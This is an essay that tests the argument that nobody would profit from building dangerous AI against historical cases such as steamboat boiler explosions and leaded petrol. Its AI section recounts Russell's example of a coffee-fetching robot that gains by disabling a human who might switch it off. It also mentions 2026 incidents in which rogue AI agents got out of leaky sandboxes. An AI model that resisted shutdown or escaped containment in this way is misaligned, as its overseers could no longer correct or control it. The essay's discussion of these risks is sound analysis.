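# Would anyone profit from building dangerous AI? The argument from incentives and the historical record

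## The argument and the conditions it depends on

The incentive argument is the claim that harmful artificial intelligence will not arise because nobody has an incentive to build it. A company that released a dangerous AI system would lose money and customers. A government would endanger its own citizens, and an engineer would run the same risk as everyone else. On this view, all of them will make the system safe or not build it, without needing to be forced. The dispute is usually about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

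Little of this reasoning is specific to AI. Steamboat owners, petrol refiners, chemical companies, banks and aircraft makers all had to decide whether to introduce something that might do harm, and most of them had something to lose if it did. We can test the argument against the historical record of their choices.

Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Anyone able to build a dangerous AI system will know that it is dangerous before releasing it.
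2. Releasing it would cost the builder more than the builder would gain.
3. Builders do not do what costs them more than they gain.
4. Therefore nobody will release a dangerous AI system.

Release here means the point at which a system leaves testing and begins to affect the world. People who reject the argument doubt that builders will foresee a catastrophe, or that those who decide to release a system will suffer the harm it causes. Few of them think that builders want a catastrophe.

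### How LeCun and Pinker put it

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Facebook (now Meta), has defended the argument for about ten years. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces an early version from a half-joking Facebook post. LeCun wrote that robots that take over the world would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety at all. He compared such robots to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn the engine off.

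The fullest statement of the argument came in a 2019 exchange on Facebook. LeCun had posted *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. It argues that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and that humans have this drive because they evolved, which AI systems did not. Other researchers challenged LeCun in the comments, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the exchange.

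Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, offered a simple example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human nearby has some small probability ε of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the robot always succeeds when it keeps running, its expected reward is 1 − ε if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore better for any ε above zero, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

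LeCun answered that nobody would build that robot. One would have to be "unbelievably stupid", he wrote, to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective (the quantity it is designed to maximise) without safeguard terms, which are extra penalties within the objective for things like hurting someone. One would also have to be "rather incompetent" to leave out a way of adding new terms when bad behaviour turned up. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he argued, but nobody has a reason to leave out the brakes. If the safeguards failed anyway, people could attack the machine physically or build a second one solely to disable the first. Later in the thread he generalised: "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such."

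LeCun did expect mistakes, and pointed out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He claimed that people would correct ordinary failures like these. He also made the stronger claim that a failure big enough to threaten humanity would not happen by accident.

Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes Yann LeCun summarizing the argument at a press event in Paris: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." This advice only helps builders who discover the danger before release. In an interview with TIME, *Yann LeCun*, he compared AI with aviation, saying that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet and hoped for the best. TIME's editors inserted a note that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. The comparison is therefore decent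 evidence that builders correct their mistakes, but rather weak evidence that they avoid making them.

His view has hardly changed since. In October 2026 LeCun, now at his own company AMI Labs, had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed that year's incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing software, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). If he is right about the cause, it is a problem for the analogy with cars, because a leaky sandbox is like a faulty brake fitted by capable engineers.

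Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, goes further and argues that the misalignment scenario refutes itself. In the standard stories, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or an AI asked for paper clips turns every available atom into them, including the atoms in human bodies. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) argues that such stories depend on two premises. The first is that humans are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI is brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet so dim that it misunderstands a simple request. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer is the same as LeCun's: "Don't build one."

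Only the premise about human folly is part of the incentive argument. The premise about the AI's folly rests on a theory that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and understand what a speaker means, so a very intelligent machine must have that ability.

Pinker also argues from history. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99 per cent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits a "culture of safety" in which governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, devices and better designs. Discussing chatbots in the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he said that people who fear a new technology picture the worst outcome and forget the countermeasures it would provoke.

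Pinker has kept to this view. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) still calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", and in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) separates AI safety, which he takes seriously, from AI doom, which he does not. (Alexander (2026), the blogger he was addressing, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that AI progress had repeatedly overtaken Pinker's doubts about it.) Yet Pinker also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026 alongside the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic, a leading AI developer, of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". Signing commits Pinker to thinking that a capable company may press ahead with something it believes to be dangerous,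 even if he does not accept the warning himself. His essay treats such behaviour as too idiotic to be plausible.

### Where Russell and Bengio disagree with them

Midway through the 2019 thread, another AI researcher, Francesca Rossi, asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered. His examples were social media systems that maximise clicks, a photo-labelling system that minimised its total number of errors regardless of which ones were offensive, and fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit, an idea he borrowed from the inventor Danny Hillis.

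Muehlhauser quotes Russell's mathematical explanation of how this happens. A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose the system controls ten quantities and its objective depends on six. If setting the other four to extreme values improves the objective even slightly, the system will do it. If one of the four is something people care about, they lose it without anyone having decided that they should. Muehlhauser objects that LeCun argues against malevolent machines, while the people LeCun is answering worry about this kind of incidental harm.

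People often base an objective on a proxy, which they choose because it is easy to measure and usually correlates with what they want. For example, a click usually means that a reader found something interesting, but it can also mean that a headline misled the reader. A system that maximises clicks does not distinguish between the two.

Russell used the same reasoning against the claim that existential threats have to be designed explicitly. Nobody designed climate change, he argued. People created corporations to make profits, and in his account fossil-fuel corporations foresaw global warming five decades ago, then out-campaigned everyone who wanted to stop it. LeCun replied that this was a problem of law and economics, which societies have dealt with for millennia. They shape behaviour through contracts, penalties and regulations, and revise these when bad side effects emerge. The two men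 drew opposite lessons from Facebook's changes to its own ranking objective. LeCun admitted that the method "occasionally fails" with corporations and governments, and called that a more immediate existential threat than AI. This is quite a large concession, because corporations and governments are the ones building AI.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell gives two replies to Pinker's argument about safety culture. The first is that advanced societies had that culture and still produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming. The second is that safety culture works because people point out how things might fail, which is what Pinker wants the critics of AI to stop doing. Russell also notes that the accidents hurt the nuclear industry, which added about a tenth as much net capacity per year between 1991 and 2010 as it had just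 before Chernobyl. The industry therefore had a strong financial interest in avoiding a meltdown, but that interest did not prevent one.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, tried to summarise the disagreement. LeCun and Zador hold that people would be stupid to build in a drive to dominate or to omit rules that protect humans. Russell holds that dangerous behaviour can arise without any such drive, from a gap between the objective and what people want, and that a powerful enough system could exploit whatever gap remains. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can close the gap, which Bengio thought uncertain. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and Russell was not. The figure was only an illustration, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion lives equals eight million expected deaths,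 so two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do.

Bengio then raised two worries. The first was that even if most builders are careful, someone might still release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. The second was that as organisations and machines grow more powerful, badly written rules become easier to exploit and the damage gets larger. This leaves people less time to notice and react, and LeCun's confidence that problems can be corrected depends on their having that time.

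### Five conditions

The argument in its simplest form hides several assumptions. Separated out, they are five:

1. Knowledge: builders know of the danger before release.
2. Cost: the harm costs the builders themselves enough to outweigh their gain.
3. Timing: the cost comes soon enough to matter to them.
4. Decision-makers: the people who decide share the interest of the organisation they decide for.
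5. All actors: the other four conditions hold for every builder capable of making the system.

The cost condition fails when much of the harm is an external cost, meaning it falls on people other than those who caused it. The usual remedy is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. The condition on decision-makers fails when, for example, a manager collects a bonus for this year's launch and leaves before the lawsuits arrive. Competition makes the condition about all actors harder to meet. In a race to the bottom, each party cuts safety because the others do, and a firm that would have been careful on its own may find caution too expensive.

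Harm can also arise in several ways, and the conditions tend to fail differently in each. A side effect is harm done by a product that works as its maker intended, such as the exhaust of a car that runs perfectly. The maker wants the product and tolerates the harm, so much depends on who pays for it. An accident is harm from a failure or escape that the maker did not want, such as a burst boiler. The maker already wants to avoid this harm, and the open question is how much it will spend on prevention. An unintended incentive is a reward or measure that leads people or machines to do harm its author never intended, as in Russell's example of clicks. In these cases, knowledge is usually missing.

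No one in these cases has an incentive to cause harm as such. Harmful systems can therefore keep appearing even if the incentive argument's central observation is true and no sane builder wants one.

### When release pays

A simple rule shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a builder cares only about money and is deciding whether to release a risky product. Release pays if

gain > *p* × min(*L*, *W*) / (1 + *r*)^*T*

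where *p* is the chance that the builder will have to pay, *L* the sum owed, *W* the builder's wealth, *r* the yearly discount rate and *T* the delay in years. The term min(*L*, *W*) is the smaller of the debt and the builder's wealth, because a bankrupt firm cannot pay more than it has. Dividing by (1 + *r*)^*T* converts a future payment into its value today: at 7 per cent, a firm that invests $13 now will have about $100 in 30 years.

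Take an invented product that will earn $50 million, with a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion bill.

| Situation | Expected bill in today's money | Does release pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Bill comes at once, firm can pay in full | 10% × $1 billion = $100 million | No |
| Bill comes after 30 years, at 7% | $100 million / 7.61 = $13 million | Yes |
| Bill comes at once, firm is worth $200 million | 10% × $200 million = $20 million | Yes |
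| Bill comes after 30 years, firm is worth $200 million | $20 million / 7.61 = $2.6 million | Yes |

The product and the harm are the same in every row, and only how much the harm costs the builder changes. A delay of a little more than ten years, rather than 30, is enough for the builder to profit, because at 7 per cent the expected bill has by then dropped below $50 million. Even with no delay, any firm worth less than $500 million comes out ahead.

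The knowledge condition concerns *p* and *L* in the formula, which are the builder's own estimates; someone who has never heard of the danger will set *p* to zero. The cost condition concerns *L* and *W*, and the timing condition concerns *T* and *r*. If a manager decides in place of the firm, the manager's bonus replaces the gain and the manager's savings replace *W*, which usually makes release look far better. The condition about all actors requires the inequality to fail for every capable builder, which becomes less likely as the number of builders grows. If each of 20 builders independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding release worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

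The rule leaves out conscience and fear for reputation, which can suffer within days of an accident. Many builders have both, and both discourage release. But the cap at *W* matters even in the worst case, where one might expect self-interest to be strongest. A builder whose product killed everyone would lose everything, including their own life, but the loss to the other eight billion people would still be an external cost. A builder who thought the chance small and the reward enormous might therefore take a gamble that those people would refuse if asked.

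### Three versions and the evidence for each

People make three versions of the incentive argument. In the strong version, nobody will build harmful systems. In the moderate version, harmful systems will be rare and people will soon correct them. In the conditional version, harmful systems will be rare if the law makes builders pay for the harm they do.

A single case of a capable builder releasing a harmful product refutes the strong version of the argument, whatever the reason for the release. The builder's ignorance is no defence, because the strong version assumes that builders have the relevant knowledge. LeCun holds this version only for existential threats, where no one would be around to record a counterexample. Smaller disasters can still show whether the reasoning behind his claim is sound.

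Counterexamples do much less to weaken the moderate version. Testing it requires knowing what share of released products were harmful, how much damage they did, and how long correction took. A list of famous disasters leaves out the total number of products, and historians have little reason to write about the boilers that didn't explode. Pinker's accident figures are the right kind of evidence, and they are impressive. But they cover accidents, where the victims are visible and the cause is usually plain within days, so a product that slowly poisons people as a side effect would hardly show up in them. They also start from a peak, so many people died before the correction came. That is tolerable as long as each failure is small and the survivors can learn from it, which is the assumption Bengio questioned.

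For the conditional version, the useful comparisons are between the same industry before and after a change in the law, or between similar hazards under different rules. Much of what LeCun and Pinker say fits this version best. Pinker attributes part of the fall in accident deaths to regulation, and LeCun's model for keeping powerful organisations in check is law. LeCun told journalists in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI is safer than building jets if there are proper safety standards, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He opposes slowing AI development, and Taylor reports that in 2023 he rejected regulation that would stall it. These positions are consistent, because one can want builders to meet standards and pay for damage without wanting to hold research back. But if safety depends on standards, builders' self-interest is not enough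 to produce it, and somebody has to write the standards before the harm is done.

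## Steamboat boilers, 1816 to the 1870s: owners whose own property was at risk

Steamboats are an early and favourable test of the incentive argument. An exploding boiler usually wrecked the owner's boat, and the engineer who ran the boiler stood beside it. If self-interest is enough to make people careful, these owners and engineers should have been careful.

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American boat came in 1816, aboard the *Washington* in Ohio. Over the next three decades, 185 boats blew up on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) and 45 elsewhere in the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The historian Louis Hunter put the death toll at about 3,270 between 1816 and 1848.

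### How the boilers failed

Western boats used high-pressure engines, which were cheap and simple but burned a lot of fuel. That suited the region, where wood was plentiful and money and skilled labour were scarce. A typical large boat had up to seven boilers side by side. Each was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Inside each boiler, two wide pipes called flues carried hot gas from the fire through the water.

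Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) point out in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. The flues stayed cool enough only while water covered them, and the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped. The crew kept the fires burning because raising steam again took time. The water boiled away, and the exposed iron overheated and weakened. Passengers crowding to one side made things worse, because the boat tilted and water ran out of the higher boilers into the lower ones.

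Crews could also defeat the safety valve, which lets steam out once the pressure reaches a set level, by putting extra weight on it to raise that level. Bartrip (1980) reports in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that British mill workers used bricks for this.

Both habits made owners money. Higher pressure made a boat faster, and keeping steam up shortened every stop, so the boat could make more trips and collect more fares in a season. Owners also could not expect customers to punish them for it. In 1840 the US Senate Committee on Commerce remarked that even passengers objected less to racing on the western rivers than on eastern waters. Langlois and colleagues doubt that racing caused as many explosions as legend has it, and routinely saving time at landings may well have mattered more.

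### What owners and engineers knew

Everyone on the rivers knew that boilers exploded, and most knew that low water was involved, but they did not know why. According to one popular theory, water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded.

In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people at Memphis, and Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham sent two men to gather facts, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them, saying that explosions were none of the government's business. Ingham then gave about $1,500 to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for craftsmen and inventors. This was the first time the federal government had paid for private research.

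The Institute's researchers built a small glass boiler, so that they could watch the water, and a larger iron one. They tested the common theories one at a time:

- They found no sign that water decomposed into explosive gas.
- Many engineers believed that water injected into very hot, dry steam would flash into vapour and burst the boiler. The researchers injected some, and the pressure fell. The more water they added, the further it fell.
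- Western boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The researchers took boilers to a quarry, raised the pressure slowly, and blew them up.
- They heated and stretched samples of iron and copper, and confirmed that metal without water against it grew weaker.

The results came out in 1836 and 1837, but few people on the rivers read them. Outside its own journal, the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report on explosions. In 1840 the Senate committee still blamed explosions partly on spray flashing into vapour in overheated steam, a theory the Institute had disproved. The findings reached a wide readership only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

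The knowledge condition therefore held only in part. Builders knew of the danger but misunderstood its cause, which must have made it harder to design a safer boiler. This is only a limited excuse, because nobody needed a theory of steam to keep the water above the flues.

### Self-interest as a safeguard

John G. Burke's history *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) describes a widespread belief of the time that "the enlightened self-interest of an entrepreneur sufficed to guarantee public safety". Burke writes that years of explosions gradually discredited this belief, though Langlois and colleagues quote his account in order to dispute it. British officials were still making the same argument in 1855, when they told a coroner that no large company was likely to allow accidents it could prevent, since accidents were expensive.

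The Senate committee rejected the same argument in its 1840 report, after stating it fairly at the start. The argument was that owners would not neglect safety because doing so would hurt their own interests, and that captains, pilots and engineers needed no legal penalties to keep them alert because their lives were at stake. The committee's reasons for rejecting both claims correspond closely to the conditions on cost and decision-makers.

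It argued that owners mostly worked through hired agents, who might treat the size of the dividend as the best proof of good management. Owners could also insure their boats, and "insurance diminishes their hazard, without abating that of the public". Engineers got used to danger and stopped noticing it.

Engineers are the most awkward case for the incentive argument. They had as strong an interest in a sound boiler as anyone could have, and the penalty for a mistake was immediate, so the timing condition held almost perfectly. But most stops with low water in the boiler ended without an explosion, and each safe stop probably made the next seem less dangerous.

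The cost condition was weaker than it looks. An owner lost the boat, but boats on the western rivers didn't last long (the average age of the fleet was a little over three years), and insurance might cover part of the loss. Passengers' deaths cost the owner very little. Their families seldom sued, and many owners could not have paid damages, since much of their wealth must have been in the boat that the explosion destroyed.

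Many boats had more than one owner, but ownership became more concentrated over time. Groups of five or more people owned 24 per cent of western boats in 1830 and 14 per cent in 1860, while single ownership rose from 19 to 27 per cent. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this change made boats safer, because an owner with a larger share has more reason to train and supervise the crew. That is plausible, but they infer it from economic theory and do not test it.

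### The laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Estimates of the death toll range from about 120 to well above 150. Congress, which had let earlier bills die, passed the first federal safety law that July.

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* relied heavily on liability. In a lawsuit, a boiler explosion was itself evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labour for manslaughter. The act also required a boiler inspection every six months, for which the owner paid the inspector $5, and required crews to open the safety valve at every stop.

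Little of this worked. The act set no standard for a sound boiler, and some inspectors signed certificates on the captain's word that all was well, without boarding the boat, and faced no penalty for it. The Senate committee warned that the rule about safety valves could even do harm, because letting out steam without pumping in water emptied the boiler faster.

In 1852 the U.S. Congress adopted a much stricter law for passenger boats. Its main tool was a yearly hydrostatic test, in which inspectors filled the boiler with cold water and pumped it up to one and a half times the working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or split without hurting anyone, because cold water does not expand violently as steam does. The law capped the working pressure of a standard new boiler at 110 pounds per square inch. It also required a water supply that worked while the boat stood still, and let inspectors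 put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. Anyone who deliberately weighted a valve risked a $200 fine and 18 months in prison. Engineers and pilots now needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke. The government paid the inspectors. Enforcement was uneven at first. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that officials in New York were too lenient with owners.

Eastern owners tended to oppose the new law, but western owners wanted several parts of it, including government-paid inspection and the licensing of engineers. Langlois and colleagues offer two explanations for why they wanted licensing. Owners may have hoped to pass on the cost of training, or to stop rivals from undercutting them with cheap, unqualified engineers. If the second explanation is right, the condition about all actors had failed and the owners knew it. A careful owner paid more for staff than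 a careless competitor did, and a rule binding every boat removed that disadvantage. This is the usual argument for regulating a race to the bottom.

At the owners' request, Congress also dropped the 1838 law's presumption that an explosion proved negligence. This weakened the liability rule, and the 1852 law relied mainly on inspection. The change matters for the conditional version of the incentive argument, which is that builders will make their products safe when they have to pay for harm.

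### What the counts show

Langlois and colleagues use the best available figures for the western rivers, which Denault compiled from shipping directories and estimates of traffic. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. Averaging their yearly rates gives this picture:

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
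| 1825–1830 | 5.4 | 39 |
| 1831–1838 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 1839–1852 | 0.93 | 8.8 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.23 | 2.8 |

Boilers became much safer long before the 1852 law, but most people at the time would not have noticed because traffic was growing so fast. The figures imply 14 explosions on the western rivers in 1838 and 16 in 1852, even though the rate per mile had fallen by two-thirds. These numbers are consistent with both Burke's account of a failing system and Langlois and colleagues' account of steady improvement.

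The improvement counts in favour of the moderate version of the incentive argument. Craftsmen kept making small changes to boilers and engines, without any effective law to force them. Around 1850 many boats adopted the "doctor", a separate pump that fed the boilers even when the boat had stopped. Better gauges and stronger boiler ends arrived at about the same time. By the 1840s the death rate from explosions was roughly comparable with that of American car travel in much of the twentieth century. (This flatters steamboats somewhat, since fires, collisions and sunken trees killed more people than boilers did in the Senate committee's count.)

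These improvements also make it hard to isolate the effect of the law, so Langlois and colleagues ran a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences on one outcome. They accounted for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower than those factors would predict.

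They also projected the earlier trend forward. The actual rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853, but the gap had narrowed to 42 per cent by 1860 because the projected rate kept falling. Multiplied by the traffic, the projected rates imply about 130 explosions over those eight years, compared with the 47 that occurred. The projected rate for 1860 was still well above the actual rate in the law's first year. If the projection is right, the law brought about a level of safety more than seven years before engineering alone might eventually have reached it.

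It is uncertain how much of the drop the law caused. The analysis has only eight years of data after the law, and the new pumps and the widely read 1849 report arrived just before it. Langlois and colleagues checked whether the drop started earlier and found no significant break in 1848 or 1850, so the law is the most likely cause of a large part of the drop. A comparison with freight boats, which stayed under the old rules, would be stronger evidence, but they do not make one. The law may also have worked partly by spreading the new equipment to owners who would otherwise have delayed buying it.

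Other figures are less useful. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) credits the 1852 law with cutting deaths from one in 55,174 people carried to one in 1.7 million after 30 years, but better engineering over those years also contributed. The detailed counts stop in 1860, so they omit the steamboat *Sultana*, which blew up on the Mississippi in 1865 and killed over 1,800 people, more than half of Hunter's total for 1816 to 1848.

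### Insurance with inspection

These laws did not cover factory boilers on land. In the 1860s one exploded in the United States about every four days, according to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication. A group of businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, thought better design and regular inspection could prevent most of these explosions. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company to sell inspections and insurance.

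Insurance alone had given steamboat owners less reason to be careful, as the Senate committee saw. Hartford, however, also sent its own engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. Because Hartford paid if a boiler burst, it had a financial interest in finding any cracks first. HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* describes the insurance as both an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection was good. By the company's own account, its standards for building and maintaining boilers then became the industry's specifications.

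The boiler manual *Steam* reports that the inspectors found 24,944 fractures at or near the seams of boiler plates, 11,259 of them already dangerous. The boilers' owners had good reason to find these cracks themselves, but either they had not looked or they had not known what to look for. It took a company with trained staff and its own money at stake to find them. In April 1869, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, Hartford reported slight damage to only one of the 2,500 boilers in its care that month. This is encouraging, but it is one month of the company's own figures, with no matching count for uninsured boilers.

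Britain had tried the same idea earlier, as Bartrip describes. Manchester manufacturers set up a voluntary inspection association in 1855, partly to give the government no excuse for inspecting boilers itself. The association refused to offer insurance, which it thought would make boiler users careless, until competition from insurers forced it to guarantee the boilers it had inspected. The private inspectors had good safety records. But by 1870 they covered fewer than 20,000 of Britain's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and the firms that signed up were reportedly the careful ones. Deaths from land boilers rose from 486 in the 1850s to 710 in the 1860s, an average of 71 a year. They then fell to 33 in 1885, still without compulsory inspection. Bartrip thinks that stronger steel, private inspection and a new law on employers' liability may all have helped.

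The schemes also left workers and the public to bear much of the harm from explosions. For much of the century, English opinion held that insuring a firm against injuries to the public was contrary to public policy, and injured workers rarely won damages. One boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could refuse to renew the policy but could not shut the boiler down. Some owners kept running such boilers without insurance, and some of these boilers exploded.

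## Leaded petrol and CFCs, 1921 to the present: one danger known, one unknown

Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) caused harm slowly, as a side effect, and mostly to people who had no dealings with the makers. A burst boiler, by contrast, kills people at once and usually ruins the owner's boat as well.

Thomas Midgley Jr., an engineer at General Motors (GM), led the team that found both the lead additive in 1921 and a CFC refrigerant in 1928. Scientists warned him about lead before GM sold the additive, but nobody knew of the danger from CFCs until 1974.

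### Why GM chose lead

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and a flame spreads across the cylinder. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work out of the same fuel, but also heats the mixture. Past a certain point, the part the flame has not yet reached ignites by itself. The jump in pressure makes a knocking sound, wastes power and can damage the engine, so knock limited how powerful and economical a car could be.

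Fuel ignites by itself through a chain reaction, in which reactive fragments of molecules produce more such fragments. Tetraethyl lead breaks apart in the hot cylinder and forms tiny particles of lead oxide, which remove the fragments and slow the reaction, so the flame from the spark plug reaches the fuel before it ignites by itself. Two to four grams per gallon were enough. To keep lead from coating the engine, manufacturers deliberately sent it into the street by adding other chemicals that turned it into compounds the exhaust could carry away.

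Ethyl alcohol also prevented knock, and Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, shows from company papers that GM had studied it since 1916. It worked as well as lead when it made up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel, and Midgley called it "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. But any distillery could make alcohol, while GM held a patent on using tetraethyl lead against knock. Alcohol also replaced a tenth or more of the petrol in the tank, which oil companies probably did not welcome, whereas a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon. In March 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

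The merits of the alternatives are debatable. A Standard Oil executive privately rated benzene blends as equal or superior to leaded petrol, but they expose people to a carcinogen, and nobody in America made as much alcohol as drivers would have needed. Still, when Midgley told a meeting of chemists in April 1925 that lead was the only material available, his own research contradicted him.

### What the makers knew

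Lead was one of the best-known poisons in industry. The physician Alice Hamilton had documented more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in Illinois. The chemist Charles Kraus, who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison" and told GM that it had killed a colleague.

In October 1922 another chemist, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz in *A 'Gift of God'?*, the official responsible for such research advised against a study, writing that it might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The Surgeon General asked DuPont, which part-owned GM and supplied it, whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that they had thought about it seriously but "no actual experimental data has been taken".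 Sales of leaded petrol began in February 1923.

The first people harmed were the workers who made the additive. They had to open the reaction vessels between batches and push half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots. Irénée du Pont had told his technical director to treat production like a war order, because "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition". Men at the DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, hallucinated insects so often that they named it the House of the Butterflies. In September 1924, DuPont's engineers visited Standard Oil's new plant at Bayway, in the same state, and found the precautions "grossly inadequate". In October, five of the 49 workers there died within days and 35 others fell severely ill. Historians' counts of the deaths at all the plants range from 11 to 19.

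On 30 October, Midgley washed his hands in pure tetraethyl lead in front of reporters, dried them on a handkerchief and said, "I'm not taking any chance whatever." About a year earlier, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. Like the steamboat engineers, he bore some of the danger himself, and this did not make him cautious. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the AI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI researchers to him.

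A version of the incentive argument appeared within a month of the Bayway deaths. Harrison Howe, editor of an American Chemical Society journal, wrote that the public might worry about lead in petrol, but far less than the manufacturers, "who realize to what extent they would be the subject of attack" if the fuel proved dangerous. He was right that the manufacturers were worried. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, later recalled that the directors were "very much afraid". They responded by making the plants safer and defending the product.

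### The 1925 conference and the forty years after it

GM had already paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By August 1924, a revised contract required the Bureau to get approval before publishing anything from the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. A Bureau official kept the word "lead" out of internal letters in case the newspapers saw them. The Bureau published its reassuring findings the day after the fifth Bayway worker died. Hamilton pointed out that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

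An unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* then spoke of "complete safety". Its author was Emery Hayhurst, a respected specialist in industrial health and a paid consultant to Ethyl. Rosner (2026), in *manipulating science manipulating us*, recounts how the journal's editors learned of this sixty years later and published what amounted to an apology. (Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in pollution lawsuits, but the journal's own archive confirmed that Hayhurst sat on its editorial committee.)

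On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought more than 100 people from industry, labour and public health to Washington. The companies argued that leaded petrol was essential to progress, that every advance carries risk, and that careless workers had poisoned themselves. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. The main dispute was over the burden of proof. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted the companies to show that lead was harmless before they sold it. Most of the public health officials thought it unfair to ban a useful product without definite proof of harm.

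Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university scientists, who had seven months. Their study covered 252 men in Ohio: drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, others who used ordinary petrol, and factory workers with heavy exposure to lead dust. To judge exposure on the street, they relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. They found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that two years was too short a time for slow poisoning to appear and urged Congress to pay for further research.

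Congress never funded the research. Ethyl paid for it instead, and for four decades most of it came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director and a professor at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe held that lead in the body was natural, that people excreted it about as fast as they took it in, and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children.

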